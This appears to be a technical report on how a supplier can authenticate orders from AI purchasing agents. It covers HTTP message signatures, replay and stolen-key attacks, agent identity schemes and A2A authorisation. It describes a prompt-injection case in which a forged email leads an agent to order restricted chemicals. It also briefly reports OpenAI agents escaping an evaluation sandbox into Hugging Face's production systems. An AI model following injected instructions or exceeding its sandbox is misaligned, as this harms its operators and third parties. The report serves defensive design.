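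The draft identifies the signer only by a web address, which is less than the working group set out to provide. IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the group's formation, describes clients that want to authenticate themselves as belonging to a specific company, developer or product. The draft answers only one of the supplier's four questions, "who signed it?" Registries and signature-agent cards, which attach further information to such an address, are separate proposals.

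A valid signature also doesn't protect against a deceived agent, which would sign an order based on a forged email as it would any other order. An agent with a bad record can abandon its URL and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want receivers to recognise them.

Some participants at the November meeting doubted that identity was the right thing to check. Alissa Cooper called it a poor proxy for a bot's reputation or good behaviour. Daniel Gillmor feared that the system would mainly provide a fast lane for well-resourced companies. He also worried about bots that have a good reason not to identify themselves, such as one that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. These objections are weaker for restricted chemicals, because the supplier has to identify its buyer anyway. But Cooper's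 point still applies to the hotel group's deceived agent, because its identity is valid.

Brian Campbell suggested using mutual TLS instead of signed requests. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. He considered it less burdensome, and it might be enough for two companies that already trade with each other. But a signature inside the request can travel with it through intermediaries, whereas a TLS connection ends at the first one that decrypts it.

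### The minimum signature leaves out the order

The text that the supplier's server rebuilt in step 4 contains no product, quantity or delivery address. The minimum signature covers the destination host but not the request's content, so until the signature expires, it will match any request to that host.

Suppose the hotel group's agent signs an order for two drums of detergent at 09:00, and an attacker captures the request. At 09:50 the attacker attaches the captured request's three signature headers to an order for twenty drums of the restricted product, for delivery to a private flat. All six steps succeed, and the supplier's records show an order signed under the hotel group's URL.

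The attacker first has to capture a signed request, which encryption makes hard in transit. But the headers are readable wherever the encryption ends, such as at a proxy, and may end up in a poorly protected log file.

Meunier and Major describe this weakness themselves. They explain that most automated traffic consists of GET requests, which fetch something and normally have no body. If every signature had to cover the body, agents would have to hold each body in memory instead of sending it piece by piece. Not requiring this is reasonable for a crawler, but in an A2A order, everything the supplier cares about is in the body.

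The agent can sign more of the request than the minimum. The signature Willison captured also covered the method and path and expired after an hour, but it still did not cover the body. Two orders to the same ordering agent may well use the same method and path, so covering them wouldn't stop the attack on the supplier.

A header called Content-Digest solves this. It contains a hash of the body, which is a string that changes if anything in the body changes. The hotel group's agent calculates the hash and includes the header among the signed components. If an attacker then alters the order, the body no longer matches the hash, and if the attacker also updates the hash, the signature no longer matches.

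The supplier's server has to check the signature and also compare the body's hash with the hash in the header. The IETF warns that if the server checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the old hash in the header.

A signature that covers the body doesn't prevent someone from sending the same order twice, and the supplier might then ship forty drums instead of twenty. The signature therefore also needs a nonce, a value that the signer uses only once. The supplier's server records each nonce and refuses any request that repeats one.

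| What the signature covers | What an attacker can do with a captured copy before it expires |
|---|---|
| Destination only | Send any request to the same host |
| Destination, method and path | Send a different order to the same ordering agent |
| Destination, method, path and body digest | Send the same order again |
| All of these, with a nonce that the supplier enforces | Nothing, once the supplier has received the original |

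If the supplier has several servers, they need a shared record of nonces, and they must check and store each nonce in a single operation. Otherwise the supplier could accept two copies of an order that arrive together. The supplier can delete a nonce once its signature has expired. If the record is unavailable, the supplier cannot tell whether a request with a valid signature is a replay.

### How the supplier asks for a stronger signature

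The draft doesn't require agents to cover the body or to use a nonce, so a supplier that wants both has to ask. RFC 9421 provides the Accept-Signature header for this. Under the draft, the supplier's server can refuse the first request with the code 403, "Forbidden", and include its conditions:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Accept-Signature: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
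    created;expires;nonce="b91f...7c";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The list in brackets gives the exact components that the new signature must cover, including the body digest. The supplier chose the nonce, and signing it requires the private key, so an attacker who has only an old signature can't respond.

The hotel group's agent may ignore these conditions, and the supplier may then decline the order. RFC 9421 allows receivers to set stricter requirements than its own and obliges them to enforce whatever they set. The two companies could also agree in their contract that every order will carry a body digest and a nonce that the agent chooses, so that the agent could send an acceptable signature the first time.

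Many companies will probably leave the checking to a proxy in front of their servers. The draft allows this, but the supplier then needs to know what the proxy checked. A proxy that applies only the draft's minimum requirements could report an order as verified even though the signature didn't cover the body. A proxy can also break a valid signature, for example by compressing the body so that it no longer matches its digest.

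### How long a stolen key keeps working

A thief with the hotel group's private key can sign any order, with a correct body digest and a fresh nonce. The order will pass all the supplier's checks until the supplier learns that the key is no longer valid.

The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the hotel group can't tell receivers that someone has stolen its key. It can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each receiver to fetch the directory again. The wait depends on how long receivers may keep a copy, which is 24 hours in the draft's sample directory.

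Suppose the supplier's server fetches the hotel group's directory at 09:00 on Monday. At 10:00 the hotel group discovers the theft and removes the key. The supplier's copy stays fresh until 09:00 on Tuesday, so the thief's orders will verify for another 23 hours. The calculation is:

remaining time = time of last fetch + cache lifetime − time of removal

In the worst case, the supplier fetches the directory just before the hotel group removes the key, and the stolen key works for almost 24 more hours. Suppliers' copies expire at different times, so one supplier may still accept the stolen key after another has started rejecting it.

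Meunier and Major write that short signature lifetimes are the only measure that acts faster than removing the key. Short lifetimes help against an attacker who has captured some signatures, but they seem to do little against a thief who has the key, because the thief can make a new signature whenever the last one expires.

The 24 hours may not be a firm limit. According to the draft, receivers stop accepting a removed key when their copy of the directory expires, but a failed fetch must not erase that copy. If the directory is offline on Tuesday morning, it isn't clear whether the supplier may still use Monday's copy. A thief would have a reason to keep the directory offline. For restricted products, the supplier would be safer holding the order until it can fetch the directory again.

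The hotel group can reduce the delay by letting receivers keep a copy of its directory for only five minutes, though this increases traffic to the directory. The supplier can use its cached copy for routine orders and fetch the directory again before it ships anything restricted. Meunier and Major advise against fetching the directory for every request, but they allow extra fetches. In the Monday example, the supplier would have learned from an extra fetch at 10:05 that the key was gone. Neither measure helps until the hotel group discovers the theft, which may take much longer than a day.

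Some receivers may check one signature and then issue a session credential, a temporary pass that spares them checking the signature on each later request. Anyone who steals the pass no longer needs the key. Meunier and Major advise that a session should expire no later than the signature that opened it and permit no more than that signature covered.

### Requests without a signature

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major argue that the receiver can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. The sender may be a person or a program, and isn't necessarily trying to hide. The draft neither requires the supplier to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives it grounds to do so.

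That seems right for strangers, but less convincing for a customer that has agreed to sign every order. If an unsigned order then arrives in the hotel group's name, the supplier has good reason to question it, though that reason comes from the agreement, not the protocol. Without an agreement, the supplier can request a signature, but must decide separately what an unsigned caller may do.

The supplier shouldn't trust a request with a signature it can't verify more than an unsigned one, because an attacker could simply make up a signature. Meunier and Major recommend handling such a request with whatever methods the receiver already uses for bots, such as checks on IP addresses.

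### Who signs and who verifies today

OpenAI and Google both sign some of their agents' requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser signs its outbound requests so that websites can confirm they come from ChatGPT. It sends the Signature-Agent header in an older format, without a label. The draft allows receivers to accept that format but doesn't require them to, so a strict server might reject OpenAI's signatures. For its search crawler, OpenAI gives website owners a user-agent string and a list of IP ranges.

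Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company still signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name under which its AI agents visit websites. An unsigned request under that name may therefore be genuine. The documentation, which Google added on 4 May 2026, advises websites to keep using IP addresses, domain lookups and user-agent strings, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal.

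Google reports that major bot-detection services, content delivery networks and web firewalls support the protocol. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists ChatGPT's agent as verified and gives the address of its key directory. Cloudflare's *Scanning links for malicious intent* also lists a signer from outside the large AI companies, a link scanner with keys on the security company Check Point's domain. But HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, says in an undated page, *ChatGPT Agent*, that ChatGPT's agent is one of the few automated clients that identify themselves cryptographically.

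Some tools check a request's signature only if it has one. The *kong chatgpt validator*, a plugin for the Kong web gateway, validates requests that carry ChatGPT's signature headers and passes all others through unchanged. This confirms genuine ChatGPT requests, but an impostor can avoid the check by leaving out the headers. A supplier using such a plugin would need a separate rule for unsigned orders.

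These signers are mostly browsers and scanners that visit websites, not purchasing agents that place orders over A2A, so the supplier can't assume that the hotel group's agent will sign its requests. If a hotel employee placed the order through ChatGPT's browser, the request would be signed, but the signature would identify OpenAI. Cloudflare classes access by ChatGPT's agent as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does, but the signature doesn't identify the user.

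## How a signature is tied to a responsible company

Once the supplier's server has verified a signature, the supplier can attribute the order to the web address `https://agents.hotelgroup.example`. To send an invoice, confirm that the order for twenty drums was intended, or sue, the supplier also needs to know which company is responsible for that address, and preferably have a contact there.

Several groups have proposed ways to supply the missing information, often under the name "know your agent". Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) explains the term by analogy with banks' know-your-customer checks. The analogy overstates how much these schemes verify. Most help a company make signed statements about itself or its agents, but few have an independent party check that the statements are true.

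### From a key to a person

To find someone who can answer for the order, the supplier has to trace the signature's key to a URL, the URL to a domain, the domain to a legal entity, and the legal entity to a contact.

The signature check and the key directory connect the key to the URL. The server fetched that directory over an encrypted connection, so the site also had to present a certificate for its domain. The authority that issues the certificate usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which automated services can do in seconds. Some certificates also include a company's legal name, which the authority has checked against official records, but a site can work without that kind of certificate.

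The domain may also belong to a company other than the one using the agent. If the hotel group rents its purchasing agent from a software company, and the agent signs under the software company's domain, the signature leads to the software company rather than the hotel group.

The connection between a domain and a legal entity is the weakest. Public records of domain ownership often omit the holder's name. EU law requires companies that offer services online to publish their name, address and any trade register number, and the supplier can look that number up. But a fraudster can copy the hotel group's details onto a lookalike site, and the lookup will show only that the hotel group exists. The supplier still needs the hotel group to confirm that the site belongs to the group.

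A supplier can confirm which URL an existing customer's agents sign under by calling the number in its customer file to ask, then storing the answer. This requires no new standard and gives the supplier better evidence than most know-your-agent schemes do. It works less well with strangers, because the supplier has no trusted number to call.

| Link | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
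| Key to URL | Signature and key directory | A thief has the private key |
| URL to domain | Encrypted connection and domain certificate | The domain belongs to a platform with many customers |
| Domain to legal entity | Legal notice on the site, company register, certificate with a company name | The site has copied a real company's details |
| Legal entity to contact | Company register, customer file, contact address in a card | The contact knows nothing about the agent |

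### The first proposal for agent IDs

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information about the instance, such as the name of the company running it, a description of the system and a record of earlier incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

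One reason Chan and colleagues give is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In one of their scenarios, an agent starts spamming websites without its user noticing. The websites use the agent's ID to notify the company running it, which investigates and may switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues concede that the company might not respond.

The receiver can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it on the way, the claimed author wrote it, and it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encryption and signatures can largely establish these things. The receiver must also trust the author, and the author must have got the facts right. Chan and colleagues deliberately left both problems aside. Later schemes differ on who the author should be.

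### When the company describes itself

The simplest answer is that the hotel group writes its own description. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a "signature-agent card", a file that an agent's operator publishes next to its keys. The three work for Cloudflare and Amazon, and their draft is an individual proposal that the Web Bot Auth working group has not adopted. The hotel group's card might look like this:

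```
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.hotelgroup.example/purchasing",
  "client_name": "Hotel Group Purchasing Agent",
  "client_uri": "https://agents.hotelgroup.example/about.html",
  "contacts": ["mailto:agent-desk@hotelgroup.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://agents.hotelgroup.example/
      .well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "purchasing"
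  }
}
```

The "client_id" is the card's own address, and "jwks_uri" is the address of the public keys. The supplier's server would use the card as follows:

1. It reads the card's address from the Signature-Agent header, where the label "type=cimd" marks it as the address of a card and not of a key directory.
2. It fetches the card. It must treat any response other than a plain success as an error, and it must not follow redirects.
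3. It checks that the "client_id" in the card is identical to the address it fetched.
4. It fetches the keys from the address in "jwks_uri". It should ignore any key that comes without proof that the publisher holds the matching private key.
5. It checks the order's signature with the remaining keys.

The supplier then has a name, a description and perhaps an email address. The "contacts" field is meant for reliable communication channels, but it is optional, like almost every other field in the card. The contacts listed don't have to reach whoever oversees the agent, and the draft's example is a "bot-support" mailbox. The card has no dedicated field for a company's legal name, registration number or country.

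Guerreiro and colleagues say that a valid card shows only that whoever controls the address published it, and that receivers must not treat the agent's claims about its behaviour as verified. The card's fields also suit crawlers better than purchasing agents. The "trigger" field can be "fetcher", for requests that a user starts, or "crawler", for autonomous scanning. Neither value describes an agent that restocks hotels on its own initiative.

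Step 1 doesn't work yet, because the main Web Bot Auth draft doesn't allow the "type" label, and servers that follow the draft ignore any address that carries one. Meunier is an author of both drafts, so a fix seems likely. Until then, the supplier would have to get the card's address from the hotel group or a registry.

A registry, in this proposal, is a list of cards and key directories. Anyone can publish one, even as a file on a code-sharing site, and the draft sets no conditions for being listed. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may add entries for properties that aren't theirs. The value of a listing therefore depends on who keeps the list. If a trade association for chemical distributors checked every buyer's registration before adding its agent, a listing would give the supplier useful evidence.

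### When the company issues a credential

AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, uses a more formal document called an agent badge. The badge is a verifiable credential, meaning a signed statement by an issuer about a subject, in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* includes a sample. Adapted to the hotel group and shortened, it would be:

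```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentBadge"],
  "issuer": "https://identity.hotelgroup.example/issuers/main",
  "validFrom": "2026-08-11T09:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "OKTA-0oa9...2s1",
    "badge": { ...the purchasing agent's A2A card... }
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z58D...Jtz"
  }
}
```

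Most large companies have an identity provider, a system such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID that manages staff logins. The hotel group registers its agent there, and AGNTCY's software derives the agent's identifier from that registration. The issuer then signs the badge, which contains the identifier and the agent's full A2A card, and publishes it on an "identity node" where others can look it up. If the purchasing agent has no A2A card because it only sends requests, the badge can instead contain a description in AGNTCY's own format.

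Each identifier also leads to a separate file, the resolver metadata, with the keys for checking anything signed under it. AGNTCY's worked example has the calling agent check the agent it wants to call. For the hotel order, the supplier would do the same in reverse:

1. Take the purchasing agent's identifier and look up its resolver metadata.
2. Fetch the badge for that identifier.
3. Check the badge's signature, so that any change to the badge since the issuer signed it comes to light.
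4. Check that the badge has come into force and that its subject is the agent that sent the order. The supplier needs a signature on the order itself for this, because anyone can copy a public badge.
5. Decide whether to trust the issuer.

AGNTCY explains that verifying a badge establishes where it came from, and that trusting its issuer is a separate policy decision. Software can handle every step except that decision. In the sample, the issuer is another web address. The supplier started with a URL that it couldn't connect to a company, and it now has a document signed by the holder of a second URL that it can't connect to a company either. A company can also issue and register its own identity without an outside identity provider.

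The badge is still useful after the supplier has confirmed the issuer's address with the hotel group, because the group can then add, replace or retire agents and the supplier can recognise each new one without another phone call.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) extends this arrangement. Each company runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates tying an agent's key to the company and a role. A group of companies agree to accept certificates from one another's authorities, and each authority may issue them only for its own company.

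In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the defenders stopped 56% of attacks with a forged or stolen certificate when they checked only keys, and 100% when they also checked who had issued the certificate. But the simulation starts with eight organisations that already trust each other and leaves out the vetting of new members, so a supplier in such a network would still depend on whoever admitted the hotel group as a member.

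### When a person delegates to an agent

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) links an agent to the person behind it. The identity-verification company Vouched developed it as MCP-I and donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which later renamed it. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs compare it to a power of attorney. The agent presents proof of its own identity, a credential that identifies the person it acts for, and a credential in which that person states what the agent may do.

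The agent's identity is a decentralised identifier, which its holder controls with a key and doesn't have to obtain from a central registry. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *kya-os-mcp*, the first implementation, supports two types. One is derived from the public key itself, so it contains no information about the company. The other points to a web domain, so the supplier still has to find out which company is responsible for that domain. The software can generate an identity automatically after a developer adds two lines of code, so having an identity doesn't show that anyone has checked the company.

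Each chain of delegation in KYA-OS begins with a "Responsible Party", but KYA-OS doesn't itself establish who that party is. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* list eight types of message and credential, none of them for proving a company's registration. That proof has to come from an outside issuer.

Vouched's *Your Agent Has a Token. Can It Prove Why?* describes a credential, signed by a central service called the "hub", which attests that a user belongs to an organisation. A valid signature shows that the hub signed the statement, but if the hub never checked that the user works for the hotel group, the supplier can receive a valid credential that is false. Vouched's claim that readers are "verifying the math" rather than trusting the hub's word is therefore misleading.

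KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts ordinary login tokens. The second requires verification of decentralised identifiers and delegation credentials, and adds support for revocation. The highest adds permanent audit records. A supplier told that a caller "supports KYA-OS" should therefore ask which level the caller meets. The first implementation is for MCP, so a supplier that takes orders over A2A would have to adapt it.

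### When an outside body vouches

Payment networks can draw on their existing relationships with banks and merchants. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. Visa approves shopping agents for its programme, the agents sign their requests, and merchants check the signatures against keys that Visa provides. Merchants rely on Visa's judgment of the agent instead of investigating every unfamiliar web address.

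The protocol is mainly for consumers who buy with cards. A merchant learns that Visa has approved the agent, and the agent can pass on information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. A hotel group that orders chemicals on a monthly invoice may never use the network. Even if it did, the supplier couldn't tell from Visa's approval of the agent whether the buyer is a professional user of explosives precursors.

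Legal-entity credentials are a more direct way to identify the company behind a domain. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation, linked to a public record of its legal name, address and registration. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and has created a signed digital version, the vLEI. GLEIF accredits issuers, which check a company and give it a credential. Further credentials can name a person and their role in the company. The supplier can follow the signatures from the person to the company, the issuer and finally GLEIF.

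For the hotel order, GLEIF's credential would identify a legal entity and possibly a named person. A signature-agent card or a badge doesn't reliably identify either. But GLEIF designed the credential for organisations and the people who represent them, so the hotel group would also have to sign a statement tying its agent's key to the credential, and the supplier's software would have to be able to process that statement.

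In November 2025, the European Commission proposed something similar, the European Business Wallet. Companies could use it anywhere in the EU to prove their official identity, sign documents and show who may act for them. The proposal would require public authorities to accept the wallet, but not a private chemical supplier.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | What the supplier must still find out |
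|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-agent card | The operator | Its own description of the agent | Which company controls the address |
| AGNTCY badge | The badge's issuer, possibly the operator | The agent's identifier and description | Who the issuer is and whether to trust it |
| KYA-OS | The delegating party and the issuer of its identity credential | The agent, the person and the delegation | Whether that issuer checked the person and company |
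| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent's admission to Visa's programme | Whether the buyer may have the product |
| vLEI | An issuer that GLEIF accredits | The company and a person's role in it | Whether the agent belongs to the company |
| European Business Wallet (proposed) | Wallet providers and official sources under EU rules | The company's official identity | Whether the agent belongs to the company |

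### How bank checks differ

In the EU, Directive 2015/849 against money laundering requires banks and certain other businesses to check who their customers are. A new regulation will take over most of the directive's rules in July 2027. No comparable law requires companies in general to check the agents that contact them. The supplier has such a duty for explosives precursors, but because of the product it sells.

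A bank must verify a customer's identity from reliable and independent sources. If the customer is a company, the bank must find out which people ultimately own or control it. The bank must also verify the identity and authority of anyone who acts for the customer, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. A signature-agent card meets none of these requirements, because the customer writes it. A vLEI goes furthest towards verifying the customer and those who act for it, but an LEI record covers parent companies and not necessarily the people who own them.

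A bank that can't complete the checks must not open the account. If it breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly, it can lose its licence, and the directive requires countries to allow maximum fines of at least €5 million or 10% of annual turnover. A bank may rely on another firm's check in some circumstances, but it remains responsible for the result, so it has good reason to ask how thorough the other firm was.

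The agent schemes mostly lack this pressure. If AGNTCY's software verifies a badge from a careless issuer, the badge format provides no penalty for the issuer and no compensation for the supplier. The parties could add both by contract, and a payment network can exclude agents that break its rules.

EU law already has one model for holding a company liable when it wrongly vouches for another. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a trust service provider that issues certificates for electronic seals, the corporate counterpart of signatures, is liable for damage it causes by intentionally or negligently breaching its duties. For "qualified" providers, which meet stricter requirements and are officially supervised, the law presumes intent or negligence unless they prove otherwise. If the hotel group sealed a list of its agents' keys with a qualified certificate, the supplier would know which legal entity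 had claimed the keys as its own, and the certificate provider would have a financial reason to identify that entity correctly.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company that was registered last week, under a name very similar to the hotel group's, orders the drums. It is a real company with its own domain, so it can publish an accurate card, issue its agent a badge and obtain an LEI without making a false statement. The supplier can detect the confusion by comparing the company's registration number with the hotel group's number in its customer file, because no two companies have the same number.

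If the firm isn't imitating anyone, the supplier may find no mismatch. A valid credential shows that the company exists, but not that it has hotels, money or honest owners. The supplier should treat it like any other new customer, for example by asking for payment in advance. For restricted products, the supplier has to examine the intended use anyway.

If the hotel group runs forty purchasing agents under one URL and one of them starts sending bad orders, the supplier can only block all forty or none. The IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would let the supplier tell the agents apart, because each ID has one part for the system and another for the instance. If one agent created another, their IDs could also be linked. But users could evade this by copying an old conversation into a new session, which would have a new ID with no link to the old one.

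Separate IDs matter even more on large platforms such as OpenAI's, where one signature covers many unrelated customers. With an instance ID, the supplier could tell OpenAI exactly which agent instance it was reporting, but only OpenAI could match the ID to a customer.

The owner of a small guesthouse who runs an agent on a home computer may have no credential. Chan and colleagues worry that ID requirements could exclude such users, or force them to rent an agent from a company that provides IDs. They suggest an automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which helped make website certificates common. An ID from this service would help the owner show a supplier that it is dealing with the same agent as before. It wouldn't prove much about the guesthouse, because a service that automatically gives IDs to everybody can't investigate each applicant.

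In this case, the supplier can offer another way to order. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, with limits where necessary. For example, the supplier could accept small detergent orders paid in advance. If the guesthouse needs a restricted product for its pool, the chemicals law requires the owner to go through an identity check anyway.

The hardest case for these schemes is an honest hotel group whose agent has acted on a forged email. The agent's card, badge and signature are all genuine, so every identity check succeeds.

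Nguyen and Husain's ATI can detect some kinds of tampering. The calling company records which model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) it has approved, and the receiver compares this record with what the agent reports it is running. In a simulation, these checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for swapped models, from 81% to 100% for altered tools, and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. The simulation ran in a single process, so it did not test sending the report across a network or proving it genuine to a receiver that doesn't already trust the sender.

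A forged email changes none of the three. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nguyen and Husain treat prompt injection as a separate problem, as does the IETF's *AIP* (2026), a draft protocol for agent identity. However, *AIP* lets operators revoke a compromised agent's credentials immediately, which limits how long the damage continues.

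The supplier also cannot assume that the hotel group's model will resist such an attack. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. The success rate was falling, so newer models may do better. Identity still shows the supplier whom to contact about the order, but it gives no reason to ship the drums.

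### Objections and replies

An agent's ID can reveal a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues point out that companies could track an ID from one service to another, much as advertisers track people with cookies. Timestamps and incident reports could help outsiders identify a person, and governments could force the company running an agent to reveal its user. Suppliers that compare records could also work out what a hotel group buys and from whom.

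Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties, so that only the authorities might see who the user is. This reply is convincing for an individual who buys something harmless. A supplier of restricted chemicals has to know who the customer is, so it can only limit who else sees that information and how long it is kept. A company can reduce the exposure of its own staff by publishing a monitored team email address instead of an employee's name.

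Services could also use IDs to exclude people who have them. A service might rank agents by their users' characteristics, and Chan and colleagues warn that a misleading correlation could unfairly cost some users access. Someone who steals or imitates an ID could get an innocent user accused of fraud. Chan and colleagues would therefore require IDs only where an agent can do serious damage, such as in large financial transactions, and would never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. By that standard, the supplier has a good case for asking who wants an explosives precursor, but a much weaker case for requiring an ID from everyone who asks the price of soap.

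Many of the companies behind these schemes would benefit from their success. Vouched sells identity verification, Cloudflare sells protection from bots, and Visa earns money when agents pay through its network. As soon as Vouched donated MCP-I, the education researcher Stephen Downes pointed out that the scheme needs outside firms to do the verifying, and that Vouched is itself such a firm.

Vouched replies that it gave the framework away. The Decentralized Identity Foundation now owns the specification, and other companies can implement it and help to change it. This reduces the risk that one vendor controls the format. But a supplier also needs issuers it has reason to trust, and an open format doesn't create those. If most suppliers accept credentials from only two or three issuers, those issuers could charge high prices and decide whose agents may trade.

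### Adoption so far

There seems to be no published count of how many companies issue these credentials to their agents or check them on requests from other companies. Vouched reports in its announcement of KYA-OS version 1.0.0 that nearly 10,000 people had visited the protocol's pages in four months, but page visits measure interest rather than use. Keisner and Hobbs mention one online merchant that has used tools in line with KYA-OS to let agents buy for consumers, but they don't name it or give the number of purchases. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* refers to "early demonstrations" and to new members joining its working group.

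The other schemes offer no better figures. Guerreiro and colleagues have left the implementations section of their draft blank. AGNTCY names the identity providers its software works with but does not say how many badges are in use. Nguyen and Husain have released their code but tested it only in simulation.

The ordinary LEI, by contrast, is widely used, with more than two million active codes. It spread largely because financial regulators made it compulsory. Under EU rules, for example, an investment firm can't execute certain trades for a client company that has no LEI. No such rule requires a purchasing agent to have a credential.

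## Whether the calling agent has authority for what it asks

Even if the supplier has traced the order for twenty drums to the real hotel group, it still doesn't know whether the group allowed its agent to order this product, in this quantity, for this address.

A reputable company's agent can easily send a request that nobody at the company wanted. The agent may have acted on a forged email, taken an instruction from an employee with no power to buy anything, or chosen the step itself as a way to reach its goal. AGNTCY cites an incident during an evaluation, not a commercial deployment, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a security benchmark. They escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, looking for anything that would help. Even if Hugging Face had known at once that the agents were OpenAI's, it would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI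 had approved the intrusion.

### What A2A requires of the called agent

A2A requires the called agent to authenticate every request by a method that its agent card declares. The agent must then authorise the request by deciding, under its own operator's policy, whether the caller may do what it asks. A supplier's agent that accepts every authenticated order without checking authorisation doesn't conform to A2A.

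The protocol leaves the content of that policy almost entirely to the supplier. In a passage that AGNTCY quotes, the specification calls authorisation logic "implementation-specific" and lists factors it may depend on, such as the skill requested, the action attempted and the caller's OAuth scopes. OAuth is a widely used system for issuing access tokens, and a scope is a permission attached to a token, such as "place orders".

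Scopes tend to be broad. A token with the scope "place orders" can be used to order two drums of detergent or twenty drums of a restricted product. AGNTCY points out that the usual OAuth procedure doesn't tie a token to the purpose of a particular task or cancel it when the task ends.

A2A is stricter about access to existing tasks. The called agent must check the caller's permission before it shows, lists or cancels a task, and before it runs any search that could reveal whether the task exists. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the same error for a task that doesn't exist and a task that the caller may not see. If a competitor's agent guesses the number of the hotel group's order, the reply should not confirm that the order exists.

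### A request that does not name the operation

The supplier's agent card can specify different required scopes for placing an order and asking for a quote. But a standard A2A message has no field for the caller to specify which action it wants, so the called agent has to infer it from the content, which is often free text.

The message "Please arrange twenty drums for the new site, as discussed" could be an order, a request for a quote or a change to an earlier order. A language model may usually guess correctly which is meant, but the permission check then depends on a guess about text that the caller wrote. An attacker could word an order so that the supplier's agent treats it as an enquiry, applies the looser rule for enquiries and then ships the goods.

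One remedy is to check permission where the action does have a name. To ship anything, the supplier's agent must call the supplier's order system with a product code, a quantity and an address. The supplier can enforce its rules there, however the agent interpreted the message. AGNTCY's access-control software does something similar for tools that agents reach over MCP. Administrators list the tools an agent may use and can mark some as needing a person's approval. The software applies the policy at each call, so a policy change can take effect on the next call, without waiting for the agent to renew its token.

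For this to work between companies, the order system must identify the customer an order is for. It should get the customer's name from the server that checked the signature. If it gets the name from the supplier's agent, a message that misleads the agent could also cause the system to assign the order to the wrong customer.

A check at the order system comes late, because the agent may already have revealed prices or stock levels. AGNTCY therefore proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. Adapted to the hotel case, a message might look like this:

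```
{
  "messageId": "9a1c...2f65",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [{
    "text": "Please send twenty drums to the address below.
             Our facilities manager has approved this."
  }],
  "metadata": {
    "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
      "skillId": "request-quote",
      "actions": ["quote"],
      "resources": ["product:pool-cleaner"]
    }
  }
}
```

The web address in the metadata is a placeholder, because nobody has registered such an extension yet. The declaration is for a quote, but the text is a request for delivery. The supplier's agent should either refuse to ship the drums or ask for authorisation, even if the hotel group's agent is normally allowed to place orders.

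A declaration may narrow what the caller can do, but never widen it. The caller is allowed only the operations that are in both of these sets:

allowed operations = operations the supplier's policy permits for this caller ∩ operations the caller has declared

Suppose the supplier's policy permits the hotel group's agent to request quotes and order detergent. If the agent declares "request a quote", it can only get a quote. If it declares "ship a restricted product", it gets nothing, because the policy doesn't include that operation. If declarations could add permissions, any caller could gain a permission just by declaring it. A2A's guide to extensions sets out the same principle, that called agents should treat outside data as untrusted and that no extension may bypass their main security controls.

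An honest company has a reason to limit its own agent in this way. If the hotel group's software writes the declaration from a manager's instruction, before the agent reads any email, a forged email can't get goods shipped when the manager asked only for a quote. The declaration doesn't give this protection if the agent writes it after reading the email.

Even an accurate declaration doesn't prove that the hotel group gave permission. The supplier needs a statement that the agent could not have produced alone. AGNTCY sketches a signed authorisation that names the permitted action, what it applies to, the task number and an expiry time. It would be tied to a key, so that a thief couldn't use a copy without the key. AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such authorisations today.

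The two companies can achieve much of this with an ordinary contract. The hotel group could agree to a limit of five drums per order and a list of twelve delivery addresses, which only a named manager can change. The supplier's order system can then reject any order that exceeds the limit or goes to an unlisted address, without interpreting any text.

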